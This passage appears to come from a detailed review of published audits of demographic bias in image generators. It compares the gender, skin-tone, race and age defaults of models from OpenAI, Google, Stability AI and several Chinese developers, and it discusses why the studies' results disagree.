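| Monk tones 9–10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.3% |

Imagen 3 also drew mostly men and mostly light skin, though less so than Imagen 2. The two darkest skin tones appeared in 0.3% of the professions pictures, or about 42 out of 14,000. Google measured skin tone but not race, so its tables can't show whether Imagen 3 has a shortage of East Asians like the one in OpenAI's results.

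Unlike OpenAI in 2025, Google measured age. In the professions test, 86% of the women and 60% of the men in Imagen 3's images looked younger than 35, down from 94% and 64% for Imagen 2. For both genders combined, the share was about 69%, down from 73%. People in most professions work into their sixties, so the images skew young by almost any workforce standard, and the skew is much stronger for women. With generic prompts, however, the share of people in the younger of two age bands, 0 to 30, rose from 55.6% to 58.2%.

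Google also looked at how often a prompt produced only one kind of person, since a model's overall gender balance can hide stereotyped results for individual prompts. The share of generic prompts that produced only one gender fell from 50% with Imagen 2 to 15.5% with Imagen 3. For skin tone it fell from 25.9% to 19.7%, and for age from 36.2% to 25.9%. Although far more prompts produced both men and women, the overall share of women rose by less than 5 points, and the people in Imagen 3's images were still mostly male.

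Google's figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's because the companies used different prompts. Imagen 3 produced both genders for 84.5% of prompts and GPT-4o for 46%, but this gap may not mean that Google's model is less stereotyped. The measure also depends on the number of pictures made per prompt, which Google did not state for this test. In both GPT-4o's images of individuals and Imagen 3's images of professionals, 59% of the people were light-skinned, but the companies may have defined "light" differently.

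### What companies can test, and what outsiders can check

A developer can study versions of a system that the public never uses. OpenAI compared portraits of veterinarians from before and after it adjusted DALL·E 3, and it scored several combinations of instructions and prompt rewriting before choosing one for launch. Outsiders testing the finished product see only the combined effect of the model and the rest of the system. Developers also have access to real requests, as OpenAI did in the alpha trial, while outside researchers mostly have to guess what people type.

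A company can also generate large samples easily. Google's 14,000 pictures per model are enough to distinguish a 0.3% share of the darkest skin tones from a 2% share, which a hundred pictures would not reveal. Comparing Imagen 2 with Imagen 3 is also more informative than either result alone, because many flaws in the prompts or the classifiers would affect both models similarly.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat these tests. OpenAI published only three example prompts from its 2025 evaluation, so they can't find out whether the 86% male figure for DALL·E 3 comes from a set of prompts made up largely of jobs like builder and surgeon, or whether it would hold for a broader selection. The conflict with the 2023 result would be fairly easy to resolve if OpenAI released both sets of prompts and the rewritten versions.

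Independent testers don't fully solve this problem when the company keeps their results. Google paid outside groups to examine Imagen 3. The groups designed their own tests and sent their reports to Google's internal teams, but the technical report contains none of their demographic findings. Contreras tested models including one from Amazon, and Wei and colleagues tested FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Studies like these don't depend on a developer's decision to publish.

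### Newer models without published demographic results

In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that its future work would focus on raising heterogeneous output frequency and entropy, which it called key metrics for its progress on gender. Neither score appears in the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) or ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), and the cards contain no other figures on the gender, race, skin tone or age of the people these models draw.

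The cards report thorough testing for forbidden content. For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce such pictures. The thinking mode generated so few that the company ran the prompts again, for a total of 6,944 attempts, to measure more precisely how many its filters caught. For Images 2.5, it added significance tests for the differences from the previous version. OpenAI could also run a few hundred under-specified prompts 20 times each. It may well do so internally, but without published results nobody else can tell whether the shift away from 79% men and 67% white people continued, stopped or reversed.

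Google's documentation has changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) has no counterpart to the Imagen 3 tables on gender, skin tone and age. It reports human ratings for sixteen kinds of task, from infographics to editing charts, and lists known limitations such as blurry small text and confusion between left and right. For more on safety, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model the image generator is based on.

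OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers "model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards, and image provenance". OpenAI counts the GPT-4o generator in the 2025 tables as version 1.0. People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

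## Outside audits with prompts that say only "a person"

A prompt for "a person" is a plain test of an image generator's default because it mentions no job, place or mood that might suggest a particular kind of person. Two audits from 2026 used such prompts. Balestri tested two commercial generators, from OpenAI and Google, and Wei and colleagues tested eight open models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the files.

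### Two commercial generators with opposite gender defaults

Balestri added the word "photorealistic" to each of the four phrases and used them to generate 3,200 images in all with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana. Balestri used the versions available on 28 January 2026 through APIs, which let software use a model directly, and then used DeepFace to estimate the gender, race and age of each person shown.

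| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini | Mean age, GPT | Mean age, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% | 31.7 | 26.5 |

Women appear in 94% of Gemini's pictures and 29% of GPT's. The pooled share of 61.5% looks like a mild female skew only because these two larger, opposite skews partly cancel.

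DeepFace's gender errors can't explain this result. It labelled 99.5% of Gemini's pictures of "someone" as women and 99.2% of GPT's pictures of "a human being" as men, so it can't often have mislabelled women as men or men as women.

According to Harvard College, a student named Sood found the same split between the companies. Given the prompt "a realistic image of a human", OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 overwhelmingly drew young white men, while Nano Banana defaulted to a young white woman. Synonyms for "human" didn't change OpenAI's default. When Sood specified one trait, such as gender, the model still used its defaults for the others.

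Balestri describes Gemini as barely affected by wording, since it drew mostly women for all four phrases. But its share of men fell from 13.5% for "a human being" to 0.5% for "someone", a large relative change. In both generators, "a person" and "someone" produced more women than the other two phrases. The models may have learned similar associations with these words and differ mainly in how often they draw women overall.

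DeepFace labelled nearly all the people from both generators as white: 96.9% of GPT's and 95.9% of Gemini's. It labelled the other 50 people in GPT's pictures as Black (38), Latino (6) or Asian (6). Gemini's other 65 were all labelled Latino or Middle Eastern, so none of its 1,600 attempts produced a face labelled Black or Asian.

GPT's white share is far above the 67% that OpenAI reported in March 2025 for its GPT-4o generator. Differences between the tests are a better explanation than a change in the model. OpenAI's prompts included occupations, and a chat model may have added some variety before they reached the image model. The newer model might produce more white people, but Sood's result makes that less likely, because GPT-Image-1 is the API version of the GPT-4o generator.

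A very small test with Gemini also suggests that the white default depends on the prompt. Jaiswal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a magazine cover showing the most beautiful person in the world. The *Beauty Standards* results page of their project, T2I-BiasBench, lists 15 women: five white, five Black, three Latina and two Asian. Fifteen pictures are too few to estimate each group's share, but five Black women would be almost impossible by chance if their true share were as low as in Balestri's pictures. The words "in the world" may have led to the variety, or the requests may have reached the model by a different route.

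Balestri suggests that the gender skews run in opposite directions because Google may have over-corrected for male-dominated training data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its data. The audit does not test this idea, and the race results fit it poorly, because a company that pushed its model hard towards diversity would presumably not have left its output 96% white.

Both generators drew mostly young adults, and Balestri reports that neither children nor elderly people appeared with any significant frequency. The mean ages understate this skew. A mean of 31.7 is close to the world's median age of about 31, but the world's population includes many children and elderly people.

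### Varied skin tones behind a nearly uniform race label

GPT's average skin tone stayed between 3.4 and 3.9 on the ten-step Monk scale for all four phrases, while Gemini's ranged from 4.2 for "a human being" to 5.1 for "a person". The models also differed on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. For "a person", 94% of the people GPT generated fell into the two lightest types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Yet DeepFace labelled nearly everyone in both sets white.

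These results can both be right, because a race classifier responds to the whole face and white people's skin ranges from very pale to olive or deeply tanned. Some of the darker-skinned people DeepFace labelled white in Gemini's images may also be Latino or Middle Eastern, since those are the only other groups it found there.

The make-up that Balestri noticed on women can't fully explain the differences in skin tone. Gemini drew at least 99% women for both "a person" and "someone", but the people it drew for "a person" were 0.65 of a step darker than those it drew for "someone". For GPT, "someone" produced the most women and the lightest average skin, which is the opposite of what the make-up explanation predicts.

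For "a person", Gemini's skin tones averaged 5.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.61 of a step, the smallest for any phrase with either generator. Most of the faces were therefore close to tone 5, rather than a mixture of pale and dark, and Gemini seems to have repeatedly drawn much the same tanned or warmly lit young woman. An audit that measured only skin tone, with the bands Google used for Imagen 3, would put most of these women in the middle band and could miss the white default.

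### Eight open models

Wei and colleagues asked each of eight models for 1,000 photorealistic, front-facing portraits of "a person". Four of the models come from Western developers: FLUX.1 schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, NVIDIA's SANA 1.5 and the community-made Proteus. The other four are Chinese: Wan2.1, Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Kuaishou's Kolors.

The race column below gives the share of faces that would have to belong to a different group to match the world population. The last two columns count young Black women (under 40). The expected number assumes that age, gender and race are independent within each model.

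| Model | Under 40 | Women | Black | Race mismatch | Young Black women, expected | Young Black women, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.5% | 36.0% | 8.8% | 24% | 25 | 19 |
| Proteus | 91.6% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97.4% | 17.2% | 13.9% | 23% | 23 | 6 |
| SANA | 100% | 95.1% | 0% | 72% | 0 | 0 |
| Hunyuan | 94.9% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen | 82.1% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 23% | 21 | 17 |
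| Kolors | 93.0% | 46.2% | 0.3% | 74% | 1 | 0 |
| Wan2.1 | 98.1% | 47.2% | 20.0% | 39% | 93 | 64 |

Gender varied most between models. Proteus drew almost only men, SANA drew almost only women, and Kolors and Wan2.1 came close to an even split. The eight models averaged 42% women, but hardly any of them were close to that figure.

White people make up around 11% of the world population by the researchers' estimate, but 49% of the 8,000 faces. Proteus, SANA and Kolors drew white people more than 80% of the time. Hunyuan is the clear exception, with about 90% Asian faces. It alone supplied over 40% of all the Asian faces, which raised the overall Asian share to 26%, not far from Asians' share of the world population.

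People aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the models. The exceptions were FLUX, which generated more people over 40 than any other model, and SANA, which skewed even younger, with over 60% of its faces looking like white girls aged 10 to 19.

The skew towards youth is just as plain when children are left out, as they arguably should be if a user who asks for "a person" expects an adult. Among people aged 20 and over, more than half of the world's population is at least 40, compared with 9% of the generated faces. Labelling errors don't change this much, since FairFace is comparatively accurate for people over 60.

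### Who is almost never drawn

Only 41 of the 8,000 faces looked 60 or older, although about one person in seven worldwide is that old. In the paper's breakdown, eight of the 41 were women. Kolors drew seven of these women and FLUX drew one, and no model drew an elderly Black woman.

Wei and colleagues sorted the faces into 24 intersectional groups, combining two genders, four races and three age bands (under 40, 40 to 59, and 60 and over). On average, 16.5 of the 24 groups had fewer than ten faces per thousand. In a set of faces that matched the world population, only about two groups would be that small. FLUX had the fewest such groups, with 11, and Proteus and SANA had the most, with 20 each.

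Seven of the eight rarest groups consist of people over 60, and the eighth is middle-aged Black women. Old people are rare in these pictures whatever their race or gender, so counting by age alone would reveal the shortage.

Young Black women are a different case, because young people are common in every model and women are common in several. The researchers chose this group partly because of *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a 1976 American case in which Black women lost their claim because the court would consider discrimination by race or by sex, but not the combination. Counting each attribute separately can also miss Black women.

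They compare the counts with two baselines. The first is the world population. They multiply the shares of people who are under 40, female and Black:

$$0.627 \times 0.497 \times 0.169 \approx 5.27\%.$$

The models averaged 1.3%, about a quarter of that. Wan2.1 drew 64 of the 106 young Black women in the set, and the other seven models averaged 0.6%.

This baseline assumes that age is unrelated to race, but most of the people classed as Black live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the population is unusually young. If about 80% of them are under 40, the baseline rises to 6.7%. Wan2.1, at 6.4%, is the only model above the paper's baseline, but it roughly matches this adjusted one.

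The second baseline, each model's own shares, separates two causes. SANA, Hunyuan, Kolors and Proteus drew no young Black women because they drew hardly any Black people. The other four drew plenty of Black people, but fewer young women among them than expected from their overall shares. Chance could explain the gap for Qwen and FLUX, but not for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which drew only six young women among 139 Black people.

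Wan2.1 also falls well short of its own baseline, producing 64 young Black women where 93 would be expected, although Wei and colleagues present it as evidence that current designs can produce a balanced mix. About 47% of all the people it generated were women, but only about a third of the Black people were.

### Western and Chinese models

A model's country of origin is a poor predictor of whom it draws. Wei and colleagues go further and conclude that Western and Chinese models converge on similar biases, but their main evidence is weak. They averaged the four models in each group and found that the two averages were much closer together than individual models within a group usually were. Averaging tends to produce that result even when the individual models differ widely. The Western average of 38% women is fairly close to the Chinese average of 47%, but it combines Proteus at 3% with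 SANA at 95%.

Their second test is fairer. They measured how far the people in each model's images differed from the world population, then compared the gap between the Western and Chinese groups with the gap for all 70 ways of splitting the eight models into two groups of four. The gap between the Western and Chinese groups was not unusually large, with p-values of 0.20 for gender, 1.00 for race and 0.89 for age. With four models in each group, though, the test could detect only a very large difference.

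Most of the Chinese models don't reflect China's population, which is about 91% Han Chinese, though Hunyuan comes close. The paper's totals imply that Qwen, Kolors and Wan2.1 together drew Asian people only about 11% of the time, roughly half the rate of the Western models. The choice of reference population matters more for the Western models. FLUX and SANA look less skewed on race when compared with the American and European populations than with the world population. The age skew remains with every reference population tested.

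They also translated the prompt into Chinese for the four Chinese models. White faces remained over-represented, though the paper is inconsistent about whether their share rose or fell. Kolors was among the most gender-balanced models in English, with 46.2% women, but its share of women fell to 0.3% in Chinese, even though the Chinese prompt didn't specify a gender either. An audit in English alone would have missed this skew.

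### Adding an emotion to the prompt

Adding an emotion to the prompt, as in "an angry person", changes who appears, even though the prompt still leaves gender, race and age open. Across the eight models, the share of men rose from 58% with the plain prompt to 95% with "angry", 91% with "disgusted", about 74% with "sad" and 73% with "fearful", although people tend to associate sadness and fear with women. "Happy" left the gender split unchanged but raised the share of Black people from 8% to 19%.

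The faces were also older when the prompt asked for anger. The share aged 40 to 59 rose from 8% to 54%, so the models can evidently draw middle-aged people. People over 60 remained rare, at no more than 6% for any emotion.

### How well "white, female and young" describes the ten generators

The skew toward young people is the best supported of the three. All ten generators favoured young people when the prompt said only "a person" or something similar, whether the comparison was with the world's population or a particular region's.

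The label "white" fits most of the models. It fits GPT Image 1.5, Gemini, Proteus, SANA and Kolors very well, but it doesn't fit Hunyuan at all. For some of the others, how strongly it applies depends on the reference population.

Whether the default person is female depends on the model. Gemini, SANA and Hunyuan generated mostly women. GPT Image 1.5, FLUX, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen generated mostly men, and Kolors and Wan2.1 were nearly even, at least in English. Only Gemini and SANA clearly match all three traits in OpenAI's 2023 description (white, female and young).

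These audits are weaker evidence of what users of consumer products see. An API request may skip a chat app's prompt rewriting, so Balestri's figures could overstate the skew in ChatGPT or the Gemini app. The open models generally come with few measures to vary who appears, so their results mostly show what happens without them. Wei and colleagues think several of the eight had some preference tuning or demographic balancing, though. If so, the skew from training alone could be even larger.

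A generator's default may also be stronger when the prompt asks for one person instead of several. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that, with software-engineering prompts, GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 produced more varied people in group images than in images of one person.

There is little outside evidence about who appears by default in images from the newest generators. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, and two Grok generators from xAI. Most of their prompts stated a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, but some left one of these out. The paper reports how attractive the people looked, but not who appeared when the prompt left race or sex open.

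Its results do show another default, which is attractive faces. None of the prompts mentioned looks, but human raters found the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated pictures more attractive than photographs of real people. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT Image 2's faces averaged 4.91 and the photographs 3.10. Alvero and colleagues already have pictures from prompts that omit sex or race, so labelling the people in them would give a first look at the demographic defaults of these newer systems.

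## Outside audits with occupations and everyday scenes

When a prompt names a job, the job usually affects the gender of the person shown more than the choice of generator does. Contreras tested 13 commercial models on mostly male, mostly female and mixed professions. The type of profession accounted for almost ten times as much of the variation in gender as the model did.

Suppose 80% of real engineers are men. A generator that draws 80% men reproduces the imbalance, one that draws 97% exaggerates it, and one that draws 30% reverses it.

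### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown made their 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, 100 per version for each of 20 jobs. They classed ten of the jobs as historically male and ten as historically female. Men make up almost exactly half of the American workforce when averaged over the 20 jobs, but they made up 76.4% of the people in the pictures. Even in the pictures of historically female jobs, 57.6% of the people were men.

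| Version | Men, all jobs | Men, historically male jobs | Men, historically female jobs | White, all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 94% | 60% | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 96% | 59% | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 97% | 66% | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 95% | 45% | 62.0% |
| American workforce | 50% | 80% | 19% | – |

Some of the figures by type of job follow from averages in the paper and could be off by about a point.

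Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew the fewest men, but nearly all of its improvement over SDXL came from the historically female jobs. Across the historically male jobs, men stayed at 94% or more in every version. The share of men among pilots rose from 80–88% in the older versions to 98%. So the newest version is closer to the workforce's gender split than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but no closer to equal shares. Its jobs were on average 29.1 points away from an even split, compared with 28.9 for version 1.5.

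Gupta and Brown conclude that newer models are not reliably fairer. Gender showed no steady trend: the first two versions were indistinguishable, SDXL was worse and its successor was better. The white share rose with each new version. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so chance could explain a single increase but probably not the whole rise. Four versions of one model family are too few to support a general claim about newer generators. An image collection by Alvero and colleagues could extend the comparison. It covers eight occupations in seven versions of Stable Diffusion and three of Midjourney, and some of its prompts don't specify the person's sex.

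These results provide little evidence about safety tuning because Gupta and Brown ran the models on a home graphics card with default settings, without a commercial product's prompt rewriting or output filters. They also made every picture at 512 by 512 pixels. Stability AI designed SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for 1024 by 1024, so the smaller size may have affected the results for those two versions.

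The male majority in historically female jobs is the least secure finding. Between 35% and 42% of the nurses in Gupta and Brown's pictures were men, compared with 13% in the workforce. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested five open models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and got an average of about 96% women across nursing jobs. With an average that high, no single model could have drawn more than about 20% men, yet Gupta and Brown's figure for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is 42%.

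The labels may explain much of this difference. Gupta and Brown set DeepFace to label every picture, which makes it treat the whole picture as a face when it can't detect one. Two of their five prompts asked for someone at work or in a workplace, where a mask or distance can obscure the face. Girrbach and colleagues, by contrast, discarded pictures in which the person's gender was unclear. The finding of an overall male skew is more reliable, because programmers, firefighters and construction workers were at least 94% men in all four versions.

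### How often the pictures exaggerate the workforce

Girrbach and colleagues wrote 3,217 prompts about jobs, activities, places and objects, and made 200 pictures per prompt with each model. They removed pictures that showed either no recognisable person or both men and women, which left about 2.3 million. For 365 of the jobs, they could compare the pictures with American workforce statistics.

| Model | Mostly male jobs that became more male | Mostly female jobs that became more female |
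|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models exaggerated most male majorities. Results for female majorities were mixed, and two models weakened more of them than they strengthened. These counts don't show how large the changes were or whether a majority shrank or reversed. A job that goes from 90% women to 85% counts the same as one that goes from 90% to 10%.

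About 40% of American dentists are women, but three of the five models drew mostly women as dentists. Women make up 48% of scientists in the statistics that Gupta and Brown used, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the models' pictures. The "scientist" category in those statistics includes psychologists, about 75% of whom are women, and physicists, about 20% of whom are. Even if "scientist" in the prompt meant a physicist, all four versions of Stable Diffusion drew too few women.

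### Commercial models

Gupta and Brown also made 20 pictures for each of five jobs with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. About 70% of the people were men, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion models in the same jobs. But they had picked the five jobs in which the Stable Diffusion models looked most stereotyped, so almost any other model would tend to look better.

Contreras's broader test covers 25 professions of each type, with one picture per profession from each model. The table shows the share of men for the whole set and for six of the models.

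| Model | Mostly male professions | Mixed professions | Mostly female professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 93.0% | 68.3% | 22.5% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 96% | 44% | 16% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% |
| xAI Grok-2 | 100% | 84% | 24% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% |
| American workforce | 81.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% |

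The models differed most in the mixed professions, where the prompt gives the weakest hint about gender. For these professions, Recraft V3 drew men 96% of the time, compared with 40% for Gen-4.

In mostly female professions, the pictures averaged 22.5% men, compared with 17.0% in the workforce, although Contreras writes that the models showed 5.6 percentage points fewer men than the workforce. On average, the models showed more men than the workforce in all three types of profession, but the difference in the mostly female ones could be chance. This looks more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of every stereotype. Gen-4, however, exaggerated the imbalance in both directions.

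Nova Canvas came closest to equal shares. Contreras found no significant difference between its results for mostly male and mostly female professions, but with about 25 pictures of each type, the test could easily have missed a real gap of 26 points. Contreras suggests that differences like this come from developers' choices, most likely prompt rewriting or output filtering, but did not test this. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the software that wrote the prompts and scored the pictures.

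The job can change the default race too. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4 generated ten white chief executives, ten white software engineers and ten Asian nurses. All the nurses were women and all the software engineers were men. Ten images per job are too few to estimate precise shares, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a contrast. A model's overall share of white people can therefore hide large differences between jobs.

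The language of the prompt also affects who appears. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used five models to make 21,140 pictures of people in 151 occupations from English and German prompts. With English prompts, the white share ranged from 43% for DALL·E 3 to 91% for Playground v2.5. Switching to German raised it from 68% to 97% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. German also makes gender harder to leave open. "Buchhalter", for example, can mean any accountant or specifically a male one. With such titles, over 80% of the people Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground drew were men.

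### The same model with "a person" and "an engineer"

A model can favour women for "a person" and men for "an engineer" without any contradiction, because its default for "a person" doesn't have to be an average over all the things people do. Let $s$ stand for a kind of picture, such as a fashion portrait or a factory scene. Then

$$P(\text{woman} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{woman} \mid s, \text{prompt}).$$

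Suppose a model responds to "a person" with a fashion portrait 80% of the time and a workplace scene 20% of the time. If women make up 90% of the people in its fashion portraits and 10% of those in its workplace scenes, 74% of the people it draws will be women. If it responds to "an engineer" with a fashion portrait only 10% of the time and a workplace scene otherwise, that share falls to 18%, even though the share of women within each kind of picture is the same.

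The wording of a prompt can also directly affect the gender of the person shown, even when the kind of picture stays the same. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested this in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* by asking for a colour portrait photograph of "a person", "a warm person" or "a competent person". They preregistered their hypotheses and made 64 pictures per prompt with each model, half in early March 2025 and half about four weeks later.

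| Model | Women, "person" | Women, "warm person" | Women, "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |
| DALL·E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

Weinmann and colleagues had expected mostly men for "a person" but got mostly women from two of the three models. They suggest that developers' attempts to reduce bias may explain this, but they did not test it. SDXL's pictures included no women when "competent" was added to the prompt, and it would be strange for a bias correction to disappear with one adjective. Their analysis combines the two dates, so it can't show whether the defaults changed over the four weeks.

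The researchers used only 576 of their 1,344 pictures to test who appears. For the others, the prompt specified a man or a woman, and the researchers measured how the person looked. Men's faces filled more of the frame on average than women's. In the two models that usually drew smiling people, women smiled more strongly than men.

The study shows that SDXL's default can reverse, but it includes no occupations, so it doesn't test the case of an engineer. In Gupta and Brown's study, the same model drew 81% men across 20 jobs and 97% men for programmers. The two studies used different prompts and labels, but the gap between 12.5% and 97% men is much too large for those differences to explain. The evidence therefore supports the claim that SDXL can favour women when the prompt names no job and men when it names one.

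Gemini 2.5 Flash Image would be another good test, because Balestri found that it drew 94% women when the prompt asked only for a person. Maurya and colleagues used this model to make 840 portraits of people in 210 occupations, but labelled only skin tone. Adding gender labels would show whether the model's default also reverses when the prompt names a job. OpenAI's recent models don't seem to follow this pattern, since GPT Image 1.5 favoured men even when the prompt named no job.

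Job titles themselves seem to contribute to the gender skew. Klassert and colleagues replaced some titles with descriptions, so that "an accountant" became "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". The study scored these descriptions together with prompts for groups. In all five models, the combined set produced a more even gender split than the titles did, but the study doesn't show how much each type of prompt contributed.

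### Chores, places and emergencies

Girrbach and colleagues began many of their prompts with "a person" and then added an activity, a place or an object. The gender of the people shown depended heavily on what was added. Women made up about 88% of the people caring for babies and 83% of those shopping, but only 3% of those mowing lawns and 9% of those playing computer games.

Some of these differences match real habits, but others don't. Studies of musicians find that people associate flutes and violins with femininity, yet the models drew mostly men with musical instruments in general. Women also made up only 24% of the people in images generated from prompts about making money, and were a majority in only three of the 20 groups of work-related activities: teaching, writing and working with animals. Few of these activities have statistics as detailed as those for jobs, so the researchers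 could only guess that the models exaggerate gender differences here too.

Emergencies produced an even stronger male skew. *EmergencyBias* covers seven models and six situations, including a fall on a subway platform and an apartment fire. When the prompt didn't specify anyone's appearance, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. The study's measure of gender skew, the average gap between each gender's share and an equal share, was 27.3 points in the emergencies and 15.5 in matching ordinary scenes.

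Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall score for gender, age and skin tone, at 17.6. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 had the highest, at 37.1, followed by FLUX.1-dev at 36.7. The other four models scored between 23.7 and 24.6. The two highest-scoring models were the only open ones in the test, which fits the idea that commercial safety measures help, but two models are weak evidence.

Gemini's low score doesn't prove that Google removed a skew either. If the newer version kept some of its predecessor's skew towards women, the emergency setting could have offset it by increasing the share of men. Most of the study's emergency prompts specified a gender, an age group or a skin tone, so these scores come from a small part of its 4,200 emergency pictures.

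The people in these scenes were older than those in portraits of "a person". Nearly 60% were middle-aged, while older people made up 8% of those in danger and 3% of the nearest bystanders. The study doesn't give age limits for its groups, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from other audits. They suggest that the preference for young adults is weaker in some scenes but older people remain rare. Dark-skinned people made up less than 7% in both roles.

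### Family income and skin tone

Maurya and colleagues asked three commercial models for portraits of people in 210 occupations, using two prompts per occupation that differed only in whether the person was "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Across the three models, 96.4% of the people from high-income families had light skin, compared with 69.4% of those from low-income families. Both groups covered the same occupations, so differences between occupations can't explain the gap.

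The average Monk tones below avoid the cut-off between light (1 to 5) and dark (6 to 10), and they show the same pattern.

| Model | High income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 |
| Grok-2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 |

When Gemini drew people from high-income families, all of them had light skin, although the occupations included local titles from Africa and Asia, such as "boda boda driver", a motorcycle-taxi driver in East Africa.

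With the stricter version of the prompt, which ruled out make-up and specified a plain background, the income gap shrank from 1.65 to 1.43 steps with Gemini, from 1.69 to 1.52 with GPT-5 Image Mini and from 0.95 to 0.64 with Grok-2. Chance could explain all three reductions. The stricter prompt didn't include a request for varied skin tones or less bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a request would work.

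The researchers used GPT-5 mini to judge skin tone, and shabby clothes or a poor neighbourhood in the background might have led it to choose a darker tone. Most of the gap remained with a plain background, which makes this explanation less likely, though clothes could still have had some influence.

The paper concludes that the models amplify social stereotypes. The experiment shows that they associate wealth with lighter skin, but it can't show amplification because it has no data on the real skin tones of high- and low-income people in these occupations. Such data would also differ greatly between countries, and the prompts didn't specify a country.

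### Where the audits disagree

Results differ most for DALL·E 3. OpenAI's 2025 test found mostly white men, while outside researchers found a nearly even gender split and much more racial variety. One of the outside tests, *Unveiling Bias* by Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, used 2,800 pictures generated from prompts for ten jobs, ten activities and eight personal traits.

| Test of DALL·E 3 | Prompts | Women | White |
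|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individuals, including occupations | 14% | 90% |
| Klassert and colleagues | 151 occupations | About half | 43% |
| Cordero and colleagues | Jobs, activities and traits | 52% | 47% |
| Weinmann and colleagues | "A person" | 48% | – |

Klassert and colleagues sorted faces into only four groups (white, Black, Asian and Indian), so Latino and Middle Eastern people had to go into one of those. This makes their estimate of the share of white faces imprecise, but labeling can't explain gaps as large as the one between 90% and 43%.

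Prompt rewriting is a better explanation for the difference between OpenAI's results and those of the outside tests. Klassert and colleagues note that DALL·E 3 automatically rewrites prompts, and the instructions for doing so may have been different in OpenAI's test. If the rewriting added variety only in the outside tests, both sets of results could be correct.

Some of Cordero and colleagues' results look like effects of such a correction. Men made up 52.5% of the construction workers in the images, compared with 93.8% in the paper's workforce data, and 39% of the nurses, compared with 12%. Women made up 59% of the golfers, although most real golfers are men. Yet every "corrupt" person was a man, and 93% of them were white. The paper's most striking reversal is that 89% of mechanics were women. That figure is unreliable because the gender and race figures for mechanics are identical to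 those for maids, which suggests a copying error.

FLUX.1-dev's results also varied between audits. Klassert and colleagues asked it for "a photo of the face of" someone in each occupation and found an almost even gender split. In the emergency scenes, the model's gender score implies that about 95% of the people in each role were of one gender, presumably men. The prompts alone could explain the difference, because a close-up of a face is so unlike a wide view of a disaster.

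The audits also disagree about how generated images compare with workforce statistics. Gupta and Brown, Contreras, and Girrbach and colleagues all found that generators exaggerate male majorities in American jobs, but Klassert and colleagues found no general exaggeration compared with German statistics. The models they tested included DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1-dev, which drew men less often than the others. Some of their German prompts also used explicitly feminine job titles, which would raise the share of women if the comparison included those prompts.

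The level of detail probably matters at least as much. The three American comparisons are by individual job, while the German one is by sector, such as technical work or business. A generator that drew every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man could still match the average gender split for healthcare.

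## What training data, content filters and sampling contribute

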